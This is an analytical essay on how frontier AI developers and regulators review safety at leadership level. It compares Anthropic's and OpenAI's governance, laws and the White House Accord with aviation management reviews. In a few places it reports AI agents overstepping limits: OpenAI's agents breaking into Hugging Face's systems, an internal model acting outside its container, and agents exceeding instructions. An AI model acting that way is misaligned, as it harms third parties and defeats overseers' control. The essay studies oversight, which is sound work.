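- If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match the safety of its competitors if they all have strong protections.

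The outside reviewer must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic consults the board on the choice and needs the trust's approval. Within a week of sending the report to the board and the trust, Anthropic shares it with the reviewer in full, except for any redactions the law requires. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer must say whether the report's reasoning is sound, identify any disagreements with it and say whether the redactions in the public version are justified. These terms are better than those METR had for its review in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

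The review is compulsory when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its November decision on models it did not yet have, so it could conceivably argue in February that no model in the next report qualifies. That argument would be weak, because the policy separately lists outside review among the company's plans for this threshold, and the trust can request a review in any case.

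On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, left open a longer delay if the company was still "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The invented airline's chief executive ordered a similar dated check for the mountain approach, although "satisfied" is much vaguer than a limit of 10 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights.

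Amodei, the chief executive, has also called for outside evaluators to have access like that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes laws that would require them, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Evaluators who work inside the company all year could raise a problem like the August wording before the executives approve a report, instead of three months afterwards.

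### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust supervises Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. It has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic says it has arranged for the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so shareholders have no vote on who joins.

In late October 2026, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

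Until April 2026 the trust had little formal role in judging outside reviews of safety. Version 3.2 of the RSP then gave it regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the power to approve the reviewers. The briefings cover model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safety measures and risk analysis. The trust can also declare that a public report leaves out too much, and that judgment helps determine whether an outside review is compulsory. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot directly order the company to halt a release.

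Anthropic says the trustees advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, particularly on the risks and social effects of AI, but little is publicly known about their meetings. The policy does not say how often the briefings take place. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that the agreement governing the trust is not public and that the trust does not have to file anything about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether trustees question executives closely or mostly listen to presentations.

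### Who could overrule the trust before the share sale

In early October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats. The trust had the right to fill four, a majority, but one of those was vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided any matter on which the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three.

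When Anthropic set up the trust, it also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a failsafe against the trustees and says the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The company's charter in October 2026 contained no such override, as loops reads it, and the trust's special share could not become ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Any remaining override would have to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

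### Who can overrule it now

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out who would have votes after the sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
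| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, co-founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

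Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

The filing says the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, which allows for exceptions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The original design gave this emergency power to a large majority of shareholders, who might have used it to protect their investment. The founders now have a central part in it, and two of them are the chief executive and the president, whose work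 the trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

Employees are some protection against misuse. The founders would need their support, and at least 200 employees will have read the full Risk Reports, so they could tell whether the trust had a good reason to object. But many employees own stock, so a dispute over delaying a valuable model would affect their wealth as well as the founders'.

### Doubts about the trust's power and expertise

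Critics doubt that the trust would stand up to the company. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic argues that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that fundraising and competition drive decisions more than formal safety rules do. The critic also complains that at least one director chosen by the trust has shown no interest in extreme risks from AI.

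Defenders can reply that Anthropic's leaders may well influence the trustees' choice of directors but cannot appoint those directors themselves. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, which gives directors legal room to accept a costly delay. This reply is convincing about the trust's powers but less informative about how the trustees have used them. They left a board seat empty while the chief executive held the deciding vote, which does not suggest that they are eager to use those powers.

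Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trustees' main careers support this view of their expertise, as they have been in leading a health charity and a think tank, monetary policy and cosmology. According to Anthropic's filing, the trust is intended to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Bernanke joined, Shah praised the independence and judgement he had shown as Federal Reserve chairman during the worst financial crisis in nearly a century.

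Those qualities are relevant because trustees mostly judge people and institutions. A central banker is also used to relying on technical staff while still making the decision. The April changes help by letting trustees bring in specialists who were not chosen by the executives alone. But someone has to notice that a report needs a second opinion, and a person without technical knowledge could easily miss the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two". The trust could reduce that risk by giving its own empty seat to an AI safety researcher.

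## What do laws and other AI developers' policies require of leaders?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of their own rules for reviewing safety, but governments now set requirements for frontier developers too. The main European and American texts call for a yearly check of a company's safety framework, or for a board committee to oversee safety. None requires a chief executive to regularly review the safety system's performance and order changes, as American aviation law does. The voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires this of top management, but a certificate may cover only part of a company.

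| Text | Who must act | How often | On what evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company, with oversight by its board or a similar body | Every 12 months, or sooner after certain events | Departures from the framework, and the company's plans for the next year | None for breaking the Code itself; fines for breaching the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The company | At least once a year | Not specified | Up to $1 million per violation |
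| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The company | At least once a year | Not specified | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | An independent board committee | First meeting planned by 31 January 2027 | Reports from internal teams and auditors | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management | At planned intervals | The inputs listed in clause 9.3 | Loss of the certificate |

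### The European Code of Practice

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models to find and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that arise from the abilities of the most capable models.

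None of the four duties mentions directors or executives. Leaders' responsibilities come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Similarly, in European aviation rules, the safety review board appears in the acceptable means of compliance and not in the law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Microsoft also signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

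Under the part of the Code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory must assess its safety framework every 12 months, counting from the date it puts a model on the market. This is a firmer schedule than in aviation law, which uses the word "regularly".

The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company asks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, given how it develops and sells them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. A developer that planned to hand much of its research to AI would have to ask whether a framework written for slower progress would still be adequate. To assess adherence, the company identifies every time it departed from its framework since the last assessment, and why. If it might depart from the framework again, it must draw up a plan to correct the problem.

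Events that require an earlier assessment include a material change in how the company develops models, a safeguard becoming much less effective, and a serious incident or near miss suggesting that the risks of one of its models are unacceptable. The incident can involve a similar model from another company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI and other signatories with comparable agents arguably had grounds for an early assessment. The Code does not require companies to publish these assessments, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these companies carried one out.

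### Who is responsible under the Code

The Code also asks signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk across the company. It presumes that a large company has done this properly if, as far as its risks make each step appropriate, it has assigned four jobs:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
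- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work on risk, and must not also run research or products.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, assures the board or other independent body that the processes are adequate.

The third job is much like an airline safety manager's. The fourth is less demanding than it looks, because the Code's general rule assigns work to internal and external auditors only "if available".

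Leaders must also oversee resources. The Code lists staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power matters particularly at an AI developer because safety researchers need the same chips as the teams training the next model, and leaders have to decide who gets them.

The Code requires a yearly assessment and gives leaders responsibilities, but it does not say that the leaders of a large company must read the assessment or base any decision on it. An updated framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The clearest link between the assessment and leaders' duties is in a provision for small and medium-sized companies, whose boards are to assess the risk processes periodically, "e.g. by approving the Signatory's Framework assessment". The drafters probably expected large companies to do at least as much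 through their committees and auditors, but a large signatory could still have a middle manager complete the assessment and send the board a one-page summary.

### Enforcement in Europe

The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can request documents, access models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for companies that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

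The Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act, so a missed assessment would not lead directly to a fine of that size. But it would weaken the company's claim to have managed its risks properly, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The AI Office can also ask for evidence. Signatories must keep track of their key risk management decisions and supply them on request, though they need not keep them all in one place. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. If the office asked for the last two framework assessments and the board papers that discussed them, it could find out quite quickly whether leaders had been involved.

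### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement and publish a framework for its frontier models, according to a digest of the bill published by CalMatters. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it as needed. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the company must also publish any "material modification", with a justification, within 30 days, and that the law does not define the term. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its processes, but California law lets the company choose those practices. It could therefore make the chief executive, a board committee or a compliance team responsible.

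The law also does not require a record of what the review considered. If the company finds nothing to change, it has nothing to publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did a careful review or none at all.

SB 53 has stronger requirements for staff reports. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director does not go to that person. This is the only part of the law that requires leaders to receive bad news on a fixed schedule, and it doesn't leave managers to decide what to pass on. It does rely on staff trusting the channel, and many Boeing employees did not trust theirs.

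The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework. If a company wrote that its chief executive would review safety performance every quarter, skipping a quarter could break the law. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer would probably recommend writing "periodically" instead of "every quarter", and a company can weaken an existing promise as long as it publishes the change and a reason for it. Airlines can also set themselves easy targets, but American law at least requires them to conduct the review.

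Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. It asks whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. SB 53's defenders can argue that published promises give employees, journalists and the Attorney General something to hold a company to. That works well for a promise to test a model before release but less well for an internal meeting, since few people outside the room would know if the meeting had gone badly.

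### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York.

The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million, down from $30 million. Even the original penalties would have been small for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. A developer that already reviews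 its framework every year for California should have little more to do for New York.

The main difference is the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amended law gives the New York Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. A new office there will charge large developers fees, issue regulations and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

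This could matter a good deal for leaders, because the department already regulates how leaders of banks and insurers oversee cybersecurity. Its rules require the head of security to report to the board in writing at least once a year. The highest-ranking executive must also sign an annual statement that the company complied, or an acknowledgement that it did not. A similar rule for AI would require the chief executive to sign the yearly review. It is unclear whether the department will try this, or whether the act gives it enough authority. Skadden also warned that the law might face federal opposition, after President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to curb state AI laws.

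### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of six companies, not including Microsoft, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now owned by SpaceX.

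The two-page Accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and must ensure that the company deals with the problems.

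Two months later the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out from a White House statement:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
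| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies say only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

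The timetable leaves little for the first committee meetings to examine. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and adopt its minimum standards on 31 January, the same day the committee was due to meet. Directors could then confirm that the controls were "present" and perhaps "suitable", on the scale that European aviation inspectors use. They would need several months of results to judge whether the controls were "operating", let alone "effective". They could learn much more at a second meeting in the summer, but the White House has not announced a date for one.

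The Accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, and the choice could make a large difference. An accounting firm might check whether staff followed a procedure and kept the records, while a technical group such as METR might test whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model. A board needs to know both. The companies choose the auditor, so its independence will depend partly on the contract, including who may publish the findings and who may end the work.

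The Accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the Accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that missed a deadline would mostly risk embarrassment and a worse relationship with the government.

The fourth layer is board oversight, which is different from management review. It does not require the executives who control the money and staff to go through the auditor's findings. A determined committee could make them do so by asking for a written response to each finding, with an owner and a date.

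### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must hold the management review described in clause 9.3. ISO's rules for certification bodies require external auditors to look at internal audits and management reviews on every surveillance visit, at least once a year. A company that stopped holding reviews could lose its certificate. The results stay private, so the public learns only that an auditor found the evidence sufficient.

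Several frontier developers announced certificates in 2024 and 2025:

- Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the certification body Schellman had certified its AI management system.
- Microsoft obtained a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and later for further products, including Security Copilot.
- Google obtained certification for its cloud business and for Gemini in its Workspace office software.
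- Amazon's certificate initially covered four of its cloud services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models.

OpenAI says its approach draws on the standard, which is a weaker claim than holding a certificate. Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced certificates by the end of 2025.

The scope of a certificate matters because ISO lets a company certify only part of itself, and "top management" then means the people who direct that part. The head of an office-software division could hold a valid review of an AI assistant without discussing the training of the next frontier model, and the company could truthfully describe the product as certified. Anthropic's certificate may be more informative, since most of its business is developing and selling frontier models. But the standard still lets the company decide which risks deserve the most attention, and an auditor of management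 systems is unlikely to challenge a technical judgement about biological weapons.

European standards bodies are also drafting a quality-management standard, prEN 18286, to help companies comply with Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff, but it does not mention a periodic review by top management. The final standard will probably include such a review, because the draft borrows from ISO's approach to quality management. The effect on frontier developers will be limited, because Article 17 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not to companies that only develop the underlying model.

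### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that these four companies published in 2025 mostly cover individual models and contain much less about reviewing the system as a whole. SB 53 has since required large developers to review their frameworks yearly, so some of the wording may have changed.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on internal councils. When a model reaches an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, staff write a response plan. The plan goes for approval to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google compliance council. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, also periodically reviews how the company implements the framework. This review is similar in purpose to a management review, and at least one senior leader takes part, but the framework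 does not specify how often it happens, what evidence it covers or what it must produce. The framework also does not specify which council decides if they disagree, or what Google's chief executive or the board of its parent company, Alphabet, would be told.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is more specific about who is responsible and when reviews happen. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results and a recommendation, then make the final decision on deployment. Every six months the company holds "an explicit discussion" of how the framework may need to improve, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before the company adopts them. The framework is also subject to Microsoft's internal audit and board oversight. Of the four companies, Microsoft comes nearest to a scheduled review of the system itself,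 but the framework does not specify who joins the discussion, whether they must look at incidents and audit findings, or whether anyone records the outcome. It also lets the executives delegate the deployment decision, whereas an airline's accountable executive cannot delegate acceptance of the largest risks.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), research and product teams assess a model's remaining risk with help from other specialists. A "leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Meta does not say who is on this team or whether it includes the chief executive. Meta says it will stop development if a model's risk is "critical" and the company cannot reduce it. The framework does not describe a regular review in which the same leaders look back over several releases and assess whether their earlier judgements were sound.

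xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) has the least to say about leaders. The company intends to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A named owner is useful, since somebody then has to answer for each hazard. The framework does not say how senior the owners are, who can overrule them or who approves a release. Musk's signature on the Accord commits the company to an independent board committee, which will need to settle at least to whom those owners report.

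## Do the AI arrangements do the work of a management review?

Anthropic's chief executive does something fairly close to a management review when approving a Risk Report. The chief executive controls money and staff, the policy sets a schedule, and the report must include a review of earlier decisions. OpenAI has no public equivalent, although its board committee has a stronger power to stop a release. American aviation law requires the top executive to order corrective action when safety performance falls short, and neither company's published rules clearly require this.

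| Part of the review | Airline under American rules | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The accountable executive | Leadership decides on releases and the SSC oversees; no named reviewer for the yearly framework review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO); the board and the LTBT receive the result |
| Control of money and staff | Yes, by law | Leadership has it; the SSC does not | The chief executive has it; the LTBT does not |
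| Who prepares the evidence | Designated managers, auditors, staff who report hazards | Staff who test the models, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with written criticism from colleagues |
| What starts a review | The calendar ("regularly") | Mostly a release or a dangerous capability | The calendar, every three to six months |
| What it must decide | Corrective action if performance is substandard | Whether safeguards are sufficient | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and what happens to plans that depend on it |
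| Follow-up of old actions | A process for correcting deficiencies | None published | The next report covers changed safeguards and missed roadmap goals |
| Outside checks | Inspectors with power over the certificate | Two attorneys general, and outside assessors since November | METR and other reviewers, compulsory in some cases |

### What Anthropic's executives approve

Because Risk Reports follow a fixed schedule, they can cover models that have not yet reached a launch decision. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August Risk Report revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The chief executive could also respond to the report's findings by moving staff or computing power, as an accountable executive in aviation could.

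A Risk Report, though, mainly assesses how dangerous the company's models are, given the safeguards around them, whereas an accountable executive also has to ask whether the safety system works. For example, a Risk Report has to explain how the eleven-month gap in weapons filters for contractors affected the risk. In a management review, the executive would also ask why no routine check had found the gap, and which other controls nobody was checking.

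The RSP leaves that kind of question to an internal review of how Anthropic carries out the policy. That review has no fixed date or named recipient. Anthropic's private management reviews under ISO/IEC 42001 might also cover the question, but the RSP does not require anyone to give the chief executive internal audit findings alongside a Risk Report.

The required decisions are also less detailed than an airline's. Each Risk Report must include plans for monitoring and reducing the risks, but the RSP does not require an owner, a budget or a due date. The Frontier Safety Roadmap gives some of the dates. Anthropic recorded in its log of policy changes in April 2026 that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects. This was a sensible way to close the item, since launching a project is much easier than getting a result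 from it.

Some evidence suggests that reviews change Anthropic's thinking. For a pilot risk report in 2025, an internal team and METR each wrote a review, with access to evidence that the report left out. Both accepted the report's conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments. Anthropic wrote that the process had led it to substantially revise its threat models (accounts of how an AI model could cause a catastrophe). The people who drafted and criticised the report seem to have produced that change, so it is not evidence of what the executives added.

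### Two bodies that resemble a board

OpenAI's SSC is in most respects a board committee, with no known authority to reassign researchers or computing power. But it takes part in individual releases, whereas Boeing's safety committee does not do so for individual aircraft. The SSC's chair has testified that it formally requested two delays. If OpenAI had to add safeguards before those launches went ahead, the committee was in effect ordering corrective action, which in aviation is the accountable executive's job.

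Anthropic's LTBT is less involved in daily work. Its main power is choosing directors, which a controlling shareholder would normally do. The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not used its right to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

OpenAI has a committee that can stop a launch, but it has published no routine in which named executives examine the whole safety system. Anthropic has most of that routine, though its trust cannot order a halt.

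Giving the boards more power would not necessarily close these gaps. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, examines "mission guardians", people who can override a company's investors to protect its mission. Gioino (2026) describes the paper's argument in the Fortune article *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights.

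Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned while the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Fried thinks the current directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023. According to the paper, Anthropic's design is preferable because a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, so trustees would be careful not to push investors too far. Anthropic's share sale in November has since moved much of that power to the founders and employees.

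A limit that reassures investors can weaken safety, because trustees who expect to lose a dispute may avoid starting one. The paper covers only three companies, so it cannot show how such bodies usually behave. Still, the cases suggest why routine reviews by executives matter. A board whose main tools are veto and dismissal will rarely use them, and most faults in a safety system are too small to justify either.

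### Who checks the executives' evidence

Much of the research on governance at AI developers concerns how directors can get information that managers have not filtered. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) is based on the Three Lines Model, which is particularly popular in finance. The model divides risk management among the staff who build the product and are responsible for its risks, specialists who monitor and challenge them, and internal auditors who report directly to the board. Schuett expects auditors to find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to recognise a bad practice.

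OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's RSO best fit the role of specialists who challenge the builders, although the RSO's power to approve releases falls outside that role. Neither company's frontier safety framework appears to let internal auditors report directly to the board.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide audits by what they examine:

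- Audits of a model test whether its safeguards and the tests for dangerous capabilities work. They give the most direct evidence, but it goes out of date fastest.
- Audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, monitoring and incident response.
- Audits of governance ask whether the right people decide with the right information. They are cheap and their findings last longest, but they can miss a technical failure entirely.

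Gomez and colleagues illustrate the last point with Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and written incident procedures, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not patched.

Anthropic's yearly third-party check is a governance audit in this sense, so it could have found nothing wrong while the contractors' filters were off. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when needed. Fewer outsiders would then see the most sensitive material, which matters at a company whose models others may try to steal.

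Outside ratings of the companies' arrangements have been low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Developers generally had not set numerical limits on the risk they would accept, which makes a management review harder because executives need a standard to judge performance against. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall. Both assessments rely heavily on published documents and predate Anthropic's first Risk Report, so they are weak evidence of how either company's leaders behave now.

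### How quickly a review goes out of date

Airline leaders who meet every quarter usually find much the same fleet as last time, while AI executives may find considerably more capable models. METR's "time horizon" gives a rough measure of the difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take human experts. METR predicts that a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours will succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

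Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so in t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6).

| Time since the last review | Growth in time horizon | Where the interval appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | Quarterly airline meetings; the shortest gap between Risk Reports |
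| 6 months | 3.2-fold | The longest gap between Risk Reports |
| 12 months | 10-fold | OpenAI's framework review; the legal minimum in California |

The evidence can be older than these intervals because a Risk Report can already be 30 days out of date when Anthropic publishes it. It can be seven months out of date by the time the next one appears, and the horizon would have grown almost fourfold by then.

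Progress was slower when companies set many of these schedules. In January, one of the main researchers behind the original measurements, writing for METR (2026), estimated that the horizon had doubled every six to seven months over the long run. At that rate it grew 3.3-fold to 4-fold in a year, only a little more than it now grows in six months. A company that chose yearly reviews under the old trend would have to roughly halve the interval for each review to cover the same amount of change.

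The growth rate is better established than any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time of 3.6 months is wrong by 10%, horizons still grow between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold in six months.

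It is harder to know what the growth means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that increases by the same multiple can differ in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary by field, and the METR author estimates that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

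A time horizon also doesn't measure risk. Risk depends on what a model can do in dangerous fields, who can use it, how it behaves when nobody is checking and whether the safeguards work. A model could become much better at software without being any more useful to someone making a biological virus. Risk can also rise while the horizon stays the same, for example if someone turns off a filter. And a horizon measured at a 50% success rate is little help in estimating rare failures, which matter most for safety. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The calculation is mainly useful as a warning that old test results may no longer apply.

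Reviewing everything every month would be a poor response. Gomez and colleagues note that formal audits often take several weeks and divert people from safety work. Even a rapid, limited audit takes six to eight weeks, during which the horizon grows by 30% to 40%. Gomez and colleagues suggest a yearly cycle for governance and more frequent audits for the controls that change fastest.

Events can also start a review. Under the RSP, if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. Its 2024 policy similarly called for a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods, even if six months had not passed. OpenAI's release approvals are event-driven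 too, and they probably keep up with progress better than its yearly framework review does. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, which is about one doubling at the current rate.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

An airline can take a fall in unstable approaches as a sign that runway excursions have become less likely. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to check their indicators against, so if a company's agents exceed their instructions half as often this quarter, its executives cannot tell how much less likely a disaster has become.

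A single airline has a milder version of this problem, because its own fatal accidents are so rare that it has to learn from incidents across the industry. AI developers now have incidents too, but outsiders have trouble getting the numbers. In August, Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container, the isolated environment in which it runs. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office (2026) complained that the company's reply did not address the question.

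Unlike airlines, AI developers also have no operating certificate that they could lose by neglecting safety. The nearest substitute is the threat of fines in Europe. Executives at AI developers therefore risk less by holding a review just for show, which makes such reviews more likely there, but a serious review would be no less useful.

The speed of change in AI is a better reason for doubt. The invented airline took six months to fix its mountain approach and confirm the result, and it was still flying to the same airport. If an AI developer took six months to fix a problem, it would be checking the fix on different models, with time horizons about three times as long.

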